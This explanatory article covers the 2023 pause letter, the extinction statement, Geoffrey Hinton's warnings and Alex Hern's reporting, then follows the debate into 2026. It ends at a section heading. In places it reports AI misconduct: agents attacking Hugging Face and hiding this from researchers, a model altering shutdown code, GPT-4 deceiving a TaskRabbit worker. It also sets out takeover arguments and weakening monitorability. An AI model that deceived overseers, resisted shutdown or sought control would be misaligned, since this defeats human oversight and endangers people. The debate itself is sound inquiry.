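# Alex Hern and the AI warnings of 2023: the pause letter, the extinction statement and Geoffrey Hinton

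## Who Alex Hern is and what the warnings said

Alex Hern is a journalist who writes about artificial intelligence for The Economist. He was UK technology editor of the Guardian in the spring of 2023, when well-known researchers and executives warned publicly that AI might lead to catastrophe. In March the Future of Life Institute, a think tank focused on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter (the pause letter) asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released the extinction statement, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

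Hern reported on the first two of these events. All three contributed to a debate about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Critics replied that such warnings exaggerate what AI can do or distract from harms it already causes.

### Hern's career and his articles

Alex Hern covered technology at the Guardian for 11 years before moving to The Economist, where he writes about the science and technology of AI, according to his SXSW London profile, *Alex Hern*. Roush (2024), in *Guardian tech editor Hern is departing*, reported on 3 September 2024 that he was leaving, so he arrived in about 2013. He had earlier been an economics reporter and had worked for the New Statesman, a British political weekly. At the time of the 2023 warnings, he was a technology reporter with a broad beat. Roush's list of the stories he covered includes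 AI, malware on mobile devices, privacy in social media apps, virtual reality and changes to search engines.

Independent reference lists credit him with two Guardian reports on these events:

- 29 March 2023: "Elon Musk joins call for pause in creation of giant AI 'digital minds'", under Hern's name alone.
- 2 May 2023: a report whose headline begins "'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton quits Google" and goes on to his warnings about misinformation, under the names of Josh Taylor and Hern.

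This account of Hern's reporting is based on records of his articles and on independent discussion of his work, not on the text of the articles. The records give titles, dates and bylines, which show that he covered a story and when, but not what he argued or whom he quoted.

Hern may well have written more on the subject that spring, since reference lists include only what somebody chose to cite. Kari Paul wrote the Guardian's follow-up on the controversy over the pause letter, dated 1 April 2023. The citations for the extinction statement include the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Verge and several others, but none of them lists Hern as an author.

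### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is less than two pages long without its signatures. It is dated 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. Its opening premise is that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". The evidence for this came largely from companies whose work the pause would have slowed. A footnote cites an early study of GPT-4 by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, and OpenAI's own technical report.

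From there the argument goes quickly. Technology that could change the history of life on Earth needs planning in proportion, the institute wrote, and nobody was doing the planning. Instead the labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that no one, their makers included, could understand, predict or reliably control. (The Guardian's headline of 29 March took its "digital minds" from this passage.)

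The letter then asks whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda and untruth, automate away every job, even the fulfilling ones, develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber and replace them, and risk losing control of civilization. The first two questions concern near-term harms, from AI already in use or close to it. The other two concern existential risk, and the letter doesn't separate the two kinds. Its first footnote also mixes them, citing "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, alongside *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about machines that surpass human beings. Gebru soon criticized the letter. A reporter writing a short article could fairly have led with either the near-term harms or the existential risk.

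The institute left the four questions open, but wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

The pause letter asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, at once and for six months or longer. Training is the long, expensive computation that produces a model, as distinct from the model's later use. The letter said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly.

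These conditions make sense as a response to competition. A lab that stopped alone would lose ground, and a lab that could not check on its rivals would have reason to suspect them of carrying on. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, the Future of Life Institute said it believed that the labs would like a pause but felt pressure to keep training larger models, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. In the letter, the institute also cited OpenAI's recent statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to agree to limit the growth of the computation they used. The institute replied that this point had come.

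The proposed pause was narrower than the phrase "pause AI" might suggest. The Future of Life Institute explained that its call concerned a very small number of companies able to train at that scale, and that it was not seeking a general halt to research or the withdrawal of products already on the market.

The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" was harder to define, because nobody can measure a model's power before training it. The institute proposed using the total computation in a training run as a proxy, so that a pause could apply to every run above some threshold. This is workable because a lab knows roughly how much computation it is about to buy. But neither the letter nor the FAQ contains a figure, and without one a lab preparing a somewhat smaller but better-designed model could have argued that the pause did not apply to it.

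The labs and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, with outside experts to audit them. The standard was that systems following the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase from the criminal law and a very demanding one for software whose makers, on the letter's own account, could not predict it. Meanwhile developers were to work with policymakers on a longer programme:

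- regulators dedicated to AI, and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power;
- watermarks and other means of telling real material from synthetic;
- auditing, certification and legal liability for harm;
- public money for technical safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption.

The institute conceded in the FAQ that all this would take longer than six months, but it hoped the pause would help channel political will.

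The pause letter cited human cloning, changes to the human germline (the genes that people pass on to their children), gain-of-function research on pathogens, and eugenics as precedents that it said society had halted. The FAQ adds the closest precedent, from the 1970s, when scientists stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA because of possible hazards, then agreed at the 1975 Asilomar conference on rules for continuing the work. Most of the scientists at Asilomar, though, were not competing to bring products to market.

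### Who signed, and what came of it

On 29 March, Kahn (2023) reported in the business magazine Fortune that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter. By 5 May the Future of Life Institute had 27,565 signatures, and the total later passed 30,000. The prominent names included two leading computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, along with Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, also signed, as did three people from DeepMind, Google's AI lab. The institute's selection of prominent signatories does not include the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, the companies whose agreement the plan needed most.

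The raw total is not entirely reliable. Someone shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready to publish it widely, and people maliciously added the names of others who had never signed. The Future of Life Institute said afterwards that it had improved its checks and that the signatories at the top of the list were genuine. Signatories also may not have agreed with every line. The institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups, and the other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign.

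No lab paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. That schedule did not amount to the pause the letter called for, because OpenAI had made no verifiable commitment and its rivals were free to continue. A year later Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, wrote that companies had instead made vast investments in infrastructure to train ever larger systems. OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025.

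Elon Musk signed the letter without expecting anyone to agree to a pause. He said at a technology conference in France that June that he had wanted to put his view on the record (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, had said in March that the people behind the letter probably meant it "as a conversation starter". He called the difficulty of pausing a collective action problem, in which each party would do better if all held back but none wants to hold back alone.

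The letter did rather better at starting a discussion. Within days, the Future of Life Institute reported that UNESCO, the United Nations' body for education, science and culture, had used it to press member states for faster progress on UNESCO's global principles for the ethics of AI. In the same week the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose president had signed the letter, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the letter, since ChatGPT was only four months old and governments had many other reasons to pay attention to AI.

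### The extinction statement

The extinction statement asked for far less than the pause letter and got the signatures that the letter had lacked. Its signatories declared in 22 words that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other risks to whole societies. The statement contains no threshold, deadline, probability or policy.

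The extinction statement was deliberately short. David Krueger, then an academic at the University of Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence instead of a longer letter because more people could agree on it. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) explains that the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told the New York Times that the organisers had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because that "dilutes the message".

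The organisers' second purpose, set out in a preamble longer than the statement itself, was to open up discussion of the most severe risks from AI. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that people were increasingly discussing a broad range of urgent risks from AI, but that it could still be difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones. On this view, the names mattered more than the wording, because a researcher who feared looking foolish for mentioning extinction could now point to Hinton and Bengio.

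The signatures on the extinction statement therefore had to be genuine. The Center for AI Safety verified signatories by email or through personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), an understandable precaution given the pause letter's trouble with false signatures. *Brave (in a) new world*, an article on the ethics of medical chatbots, reports more than 350 signatories on the day of release, a small fraction of the pause letter's total.

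Altman signed, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Signing did not mean they had changed their minds about a pause, because the sentence committed them to no action and a company could sign it and still start a larger training run. Hendrycks went further in the press release, calling for guardrails, new institutions and the level of international effort that had gone into reducing the risk of nuclear war. He also named malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks for governments and industry to deal with at the same time. The signatories had put their names only to the sentence, not to these remarks.

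## Hinton's testimony and the signatures of other experts

Geoffrey Hinton is the first signatory listed on the extinction statement. Four weeks before its release, he told the New York Times that he was leaving Google, and in the following days he gave a series of interviews about what had changed his mind. He offered an argument that a reporter could analyse and partly check, whereas the extinction statement and the pause letter contain little argument.

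### Why he left Google

Hinton was 75 and had worked at Google since 2013, when the company bought his firm, DNN Research, for $44 million. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google. He denied leaving to criticise the company, which he said "has acted very responsibly", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). Brown reported from a conference that week, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, that Hinton's age was another reason.

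Hinton gave two slightly different accounts of how his job at Google had affected what he said. Chloe Taylor's *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’* (2023) quotes him telling MIT Technology Review that as long as Google paid him, he could not discuss AI safety without worrying about its business. He was more careful in a PBS interview on 5 May, which Bennett and Cuevas published as a transcript. There he said that he could have spoken freely at Google, but that people who work for a company inevitably censor themselves. He did not accuse Google of silencing him in either account.

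Most of the dangers Hinton listed for PBS were near-term: so much fake news that nobody knows what is true, polarisation, and job losses while the gains might go only to the rich. He also mentioned bias and discrimination. He then said that many other people were talking about those risks and that he wanted to talk about a different one, that superintelligent AI might take control from people.

Hinton did not want AI research to stop. He told CNN he hadn't signed the pause letter because "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't" (Korn, *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*). He also expected great benefits, especially in medicine, and proposed spending roughly as much on keeping AI under control as on making it more powerful. This position seems to conflict with his remark to the New York Times that scientists should not scale AI up further until they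 understood whether they could control it. His remarks at the conference probably explain the difference. He said there that stopping might be rational, but that it was naive to expect it while companies and countries were competing.

### The steps of the argument

Hinton's argument starts with how neural networks store knowledge. A network holds what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one artificial neuron affects another, and training adjusts them. Digital computers follow instructions exactly, so engineers can run identical copies of a network on thousands of machines, show each copy different data, and average the resulting changes to the weights. Every copy then has what all of them learned. Hinton compared this to 10,000 people who each automatically know whatever any one of them finds out. People have to teach one another, which is slow. In the abstract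 of a talk at MIT that November, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) described the drawbacks of the digital method as high energy use and the need for precisely made hardware.

This technical claim is correct, and companies do train large models in this way. Hinton's word "instantly" is a simplification, though. The copies pool what they learn during training, but a chatbot doesn't share whatever a user tells it with all the other copies.

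Hinton next argued that digital networks may be a better form of intelligence than brains. He told PBS that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and the networks of 2023 only about a trillion, yet a network could learn much more than any one person knows. This suggested to him that the network's learning algorithm was better than the brain's. That conclusion is an inference from the figures, and his earlier point about copying weakens it. A network whose copies read thousands of datasets at once might know more simply because it has read more. Children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of that text, which counts in favour of the brain. Hinton hedged this claim too, saying in the abstract that the mechanics of copying "lead" him to believe that digital computation is "probably" far better at acquiring knowledge and "may soon" be much more intelligent than people. He also told the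 BBC that GPT-4 still reasoned less well than a person.

The shortened timeline is a judgement as well. Hinton had long thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. In May 2023 he said he had "suddenly switched" his views and now thought they were very close. He compared the AI of five years earlier with that of the day and projected the difference forwards, which works only if progress keeps its pace. So far the projection has held up well. In September 2026 Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described "breathtaking leaps" within a year in AI's autonomy, its skill at cyberattacks and its ability to speed up AI research.

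Superior intelligence would not by itself make a machine dangerous, so Hinton also had to explain why a machine might seek power. If people give a system a goal, they may let it set subgoals, as a traveller who wants to reach the airport first looks for a taxi. Getting more control is a subgoal that helps with almost every other goal. Hinton argued that a capable system would quickly notice this and might seek power to carry out a reasonable request. He set aside the question of whether the system would have to be sentient.

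It is close to a truism that control is useful for most purposes, but whether real systems will act on that is an empirical question. In 2023 Hinton mostly answered it with hypothetical cases, such as Vladimir Putin giving robots the power to set their own subgoals. By 2026 he could point to a real incident. That July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Hinton's account that the agents had instructions to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and that they learned to collaborate and conspired to hide what they had done from researchers. The incident is good evidence that agents can adopt means nobody intended, but weaker evidence that they seek power in general.

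Hinton also addressed the objection that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people meant. He agreed that it might. A moderately intelligent system told to reduce carbon dioxide could decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less of the gas so they could live in a better world. He still expected the smarter system to take control much of the time, because "that's the way to get stuff done".

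The last step of the argument is that people could not prevent this. Hinton told CNN that less intelligent beings have rarely controlled more intelligent ones. He said a much smarter system could program its way around restrictions or manipulate people into doing what it wanted. An adult who asks a two-year-old to choose between peas and cauliflower hides the option of eating neither, and a system that had read Machiavelli and every novel ever written might manipulate adults as easily.

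This least technical part of the argument generalises from animals and people to machines whose makers choose their training. Hinton has since made a partial exception to it. In December 2025 he told Zhao (2025) that a baby does control its more intelligent mother, and that the safest course might be to build AI that cares for people similarly. He had raised a similar hope, with the words "but maybe not", in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*. He is less hopeful about restraining AI. Egan reported that in August 2026, after the agents' escapes, Hinton told CNN he didn't believe people could keep control just by outthinking such systems.

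### What the signatures add

The extinction statement made it harder to believe that Hinton was an eccentric, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with much of their senior staff. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI; Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer; and professors from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Some signatories, such as Bill Gates and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, are not AI researchers, so their support is weak evidence of what neural networks can do.

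The statement showed that worry about extinction from AI was common among people who built these systems, but it was not a poll, and how common the worry was remained unclear. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, explains that the organisers first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and that it then reached the major labs, where some employees signed. Nobody published a count of those who read it and declined. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety fairly described it as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such concerns only in private.

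Taken literally, signing the statement meant agreeing that reducing the risk of extinction deserves global priority, which seems to presuppose that the risk is real. Not every signatory believed it was. Two days after the release, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had signed but did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as placing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war among the risks worth taking seriously without panic. The headlines about extinction surprised him, and he admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction".

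Schneier may have been unusual, but his case shows that a reporter can't infer what signatories believe from their signatures and has to ask them. This applies especially to the company heads, whom critics suspected of commercial motives.

### The third Turing Award winner

Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, one of the highest honours in computing, for their work on neural networks. Bengio signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, and said in 2023 that watching AI become a possible threat had left him feeling "lost". He has not softened his view since. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* that Bengio had warned that machines with "preservation goals" of their own could threaten humanity within ten years.

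LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had not signed the statement when it came out, and the Center for AI Safety noted that no leader from Meta had. Two weeks later, at a press event in Paris, he called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous", according to *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023). TechSpot reported that he was still using similar language in 2024.

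LeCun agreed with Hinton that machines would eventually outsmart people. He said there was "no question" about it, though it would not happen for many years. But he argued that fear of a takeover projected human nature onto machines, and that an AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch. He also said that people would not build a system if they realised it was unsafe. He compared the worry to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one.

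Hinton's argument about subgoals is a reasonable reply to the first point, since it requires only a goal and some competence, not a human desire for power. On the off switch, he told RNZ's *The good, the bad, and the apocalypse* (2025) that a superintelligent system might persuade people to leave it on. The same article mentions a test in which, according to the research group Palisade Research, an OpenAI model altered shutdown code to avoid being switched off, despite clear instructions. LeCun's assurance that people would not build an unsafe system is also doubtful because of competition. His turbojet comparison works better as a warning against designing safeguards for machines that don't exist yet. But engineers made jets reliable partly by studying crashes, and a loss of control might not leave anyone able to learn from it.

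Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all know how neural networks learn, and LeCun did not dispute the others on that. He disagreed with them about how future machines would behave and what companies would do about it. A Turing Award does little to qualify someone to predict either, so the two-to-one split among them doesn't settle the matter.

### What nobody could estimate

A reporter can learn from testimony like Hinton's that well-informed people are worried, and why. His carried extra weight because he had reversed a view he had held for decades and said he regretted his life's work, both uncomfortable things for a scientist to do. Other researchers could check the technical steps in his argument, but nobody can calculate a probability of extinction from it, because there is no record of earlier AI takeovers.

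The number of people who are worried is not strong evidence of the danger either. At a Yale meeting in June 2023, 42% of 119 chief executives said that AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. The respondents included the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, so the result is better evidence of how business leaders felt about AI than of the danger.

Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in physics in 2024, told CBS in 2025 that the chance of AI taking control was very likely more than 1% and less than 99%, and put his own estimate at "sort of 10% to 20%", according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. Fortune (2025) also quoted him as saying that AI would make "a few people much richer and most people poorer". He had become more critical of Google as well. After it dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons, he told RNZ that the company's principles had been for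 sale.

The odds of human extinction became front-page news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

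Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) named Hinton and Paul Christiano among those who then supported the warning. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, and has advised the US government on testing AI models. He was joining the board and safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. He wrote that there was now a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and that most people could die. Semafor described him as a longstanding believer that AI would develop fairly gradually and be made safe, which makes his alarm more informative than the same words from a habitual pessimist.

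Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed "a not unreasonable estimate". But *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, reports that he added in the same interview that nobody knew how to produce a sensible one. His agreement with Hubinger's figure is therefore not a second measurement of the risk. Hinton also said he had once thought a catastrophe might come within 30 to 50 years, then within 10 to 20, and now within perhaps ten or less. Axios explained that people inside a lab can use a 10% chance of doom as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas hardly anyone outside would board a plane with those odds.

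After briefing US senators that month, Hinton said that Congress might have only a year left to act. Given the uncertainty, he called for independent evaluators to test models, under a system similar to drug regulation.

Christiano's later figures are hard to compare because they measure different things. In September he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and called these his subjective beliefs. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reported that he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 10 November that the most likely cause of death for most of them was "an AI accident". He also gave a figure of "maybe 20 percent" for the coming year, but this covered any outcome in which misaligned AI stops people from living normally, including collateral damage, so it is not directly comparable with the 4% from September. Wilkins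 (2026) opened *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved* by saying that a coin toss might be the best odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so". Christiano had given no date for the coin toss, and had applied it only to a world that builds AI as quickly and easily as it can.

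## The charge of hype and the argument about present harms

Critics started answering the pause letter as soon as it became news, and others made similar criticisms of the extinction statement two months later. They usually called the warnings hype, which could mean that the warnings exaggerated what AI could do or that they served the companies selling it. Many critics also argued that talk of extinction takes attention away from near-term harms. One of these claims can be right while another is wrong, since a company can profit from a warning that is true.

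### Exaggeration

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, wrote on Twitter that the pause letter was "dripping with AI hype". Hendrix (2023) reported in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* that she welcomed the letter's question about propaganda but called its later questions, on jobs, nonhuman minds and loss of control, "unhinged". Alex Engler, who studied AI policy at the Brookings Institution, said the letter would have been more credible if its hypothetical cases had reflected how large models work.

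Bender had co-written the "Stochastic Parrots" paper that the letter cites. On 31 March she and her co-authors, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied through the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) argued that talk of powerful digital minds inflates what the systems can do and makes people imagine a sentient being behind the text. A "stochastic parrot" is a program that picks each next word using patterns in a vast body of text, without understanding the context. The four wrote that people who believe in such a mind trust its output too readily and hold the machine responsible for what its builders did, harms that exaggeration can cause even without any mention of extinction.

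Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, made a more testable case in *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, comments that the Science Media Centre, a British press office, gathered for journalists. He said language models invented facts and, more seriously, could not reliably make complex plans and carry them out in the real world. People also still set the goals, which he called a strong safeguard. He nonetheless thought the time to start planning for much more powerful systems was "certainly now". Noel Sharkey of Sheffield was blunter, saying there was no existential threat "or any evidence for one".

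Nello Cristianini of Bath complained that the extinction statement gave no scenario in which eight billion people would die. He pointed out that unemployment, misinformation and discrimination would not kill everyone, and he thought the statement's writers ought to explain what would. The criticism is fair, because Hinton had described how a machine might take control, but humanity could lose control without dying out.

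In its answers to critics, the Future of Life Institute conceded some of this. It assumed that AI matching the best people at almost any task was possible and might come sooner than many expected, but added, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this." It also pointed to what existing systems had done. In 2022 researchers had shown that a model for finding medicines could generate new biochemical weapons, and OpenAI had documented that GPT-4 could, with prompting, trick a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a captcha. These are good examples of misuse and deception, but they don't show that a machine could take over, and Engler could have accepted both without changing his mind.

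Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose work the pause letter also cites, answered differently, telling Reuters that it was sensible to consider black swan events, which seem unlikely but would be devastating. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2023) turned this thought into an argument about the burden of proof. He starts from the rule of risk management that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was criticizing an editorial in which *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday".

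Price illustrated the rule with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price took that as a very crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that might kill everybody. People therefore need to be extraordinarily sure to set the worry aside, but not to take it seriously. Price thought Nature's editors could not possibly have had the expertise to be that sure.

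The obvious objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could then demand action by inventing a large enough catastrophe. Price replied that this did not apply to AI, because the probabilities people had put forward were far from tiny. But his reply relies on the judgement of experts, and they disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that those least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew more, or perhaps people read up on the subject because they already worry.

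Price's argument counters Sharkey's flat denial but barely addresses Engler's complaint, because the risk could deserve attention even if the pause letter described GPT-4 badly.

### What the evidence of 2026 changes

Much is now known about whether AI would become as capable as the warnings implied. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, reviewing internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. According to the summary of the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

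The exact multiple is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other labs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Even the low figures are hard to reconcile with the view some held in 2023 that these systems were only parrots, because a system that only parroted text would not speed up the research.

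El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, critically re-examined the case for extinction as a chain with three links: an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster; superintelligence; and lethal misalignment, in which the resulting system's goals are deadly to people. METR's findings bear mainly on the explosion, showing that AI is contributing to its own improvement and that no obvious bottleneck would stop further acceleration over the next year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), arguing that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. It is far from certain that it will, but the possibility is no longer fanciful.

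The evidence on misalignment is less direct. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before their release. Part of its work concerns monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. A common monitoring method is to have a second AI read an agent's actions and the reasoning text the agent writes as it plans. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. It added that developers could not yet guarantee that their systems would behave as intended, and that incidents, including one in the institute's own tests, showed that the systems sometimes did not.

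This makes the safeguard that Cohn relied on in 2023 look weaker. People may still set the goals, but they are finding it harder to check how a system pursues them. A system that is hard to watch may still behave well, but its overseers would have less evidence of whether it does.

Greater capability removes one reason for dismissing the warnings, that the machines could never do anything so dramatic. To cause extinction, a system would also have to pursue aims that people don't share, have enough access to act on them and defeat whatever safeguards remained. The damage would have to be total, and many disasters leave survivors who can recover. No benchmark measures all of these conditions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) treats capability and risk separately. It agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of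 mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that the same models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz drew a much darker conclusion from METR's work, writing in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that if AI came to improve itself that quickly, it would be likely to cause everyone to die. His pessimism rests on his view of how hard such systems would be to control, which METR had not measured.

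The charge of exaggeration has therefore held up poorly as a claim about where AI was heading, but better as a criticism of how the pause letter described the models of March 2023.

### Who gains from the warnings

Bender also complained that the hype was "helping those building this stuff sell it". A product that might end civilisation must be very powerful, which appeals to buyers and investors. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected that the pause letter would benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* makes the argument more personal, saying that Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried kept their names in the press and looked like visionaries by warning about AI, though it allows that they might have believed their warnings.

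A second way to profit is regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules meant to bind them. Large companies can afford licences, audits and compliance staff that would put a small rival out of business, so a costly rule may protect the firms that asked for it. Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor at Gresham College in London, told the Science Media Centre that it was unusual for technology leaders to call for more regulation of their own business, and that people should be alert for "some anti-competitive special pleading". He still took the danger seriously, comparing superintelligent AI to a large number of aliens with internet access. He thought it prudent to treat them as a threat unless someone could prove that they couldn't wipe people out.

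Nature's editors thought that fear of an all-powerful machine helped technology firms by weakening the arguments for regulation. Thomas suspected nearly the reverse, that the firms wanted regulation and would bend it to their advantage. Each might be true of some company. But if a critic counts both support for rules and resistance to them as proof of self-interest, nothing a company does could disprove the charge.

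The accusation fits the pause letter rather poorly. A pause would have delayed the leading labs and cost them money, and their heads did not sign. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that Margaret Mitchell instead said the letter promoted priorities that suited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that Musk's foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that it was "quite hilarious" to think Musk was trying to slow down the competition, and that Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

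The extinction statement is easier to criticize, because the company heads lost nothing by signing it. Their motives are a reason to discount their testimony somewhat, but not Hinton's, since he gave up a job at Google to speak. Those motives also have no bearing on whether the danger is real.

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), by two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best evidence on why less famous people signed. The students emailed the first hundred signatories of the pause letter whose addresses were public, and nearly all the early ones from their own university. They received 37 contributions from 143 emails and interviewed 21 signatories. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University,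 signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line".

Vardi and the others signed because they thought AI companies were moving too fast, and they wanted developers, regulators or the public to notice. Many of their worries were about the present: misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, people growing attached to chatbots, and the concentration of power in a few firms. The psychiatry professor Peter Reiner hoped the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. A few feared extinction. The software researcher James Koppel argued that even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

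Only about a quarter of the people contacted replied, and all of those surveyed had signed, so the percentages would mean little. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledged both problems. Their interviews do show that a person could sign the pause letter mainly because of near-term harms. That counts against treating the signatories as publicists for AI, and equally against citing their number as evidence that experts believe in the existential risk. The interviews don't show why Sam Altman or Demis Hassabis signed the extinction statement.

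### Whether existential risk crowds out present harms

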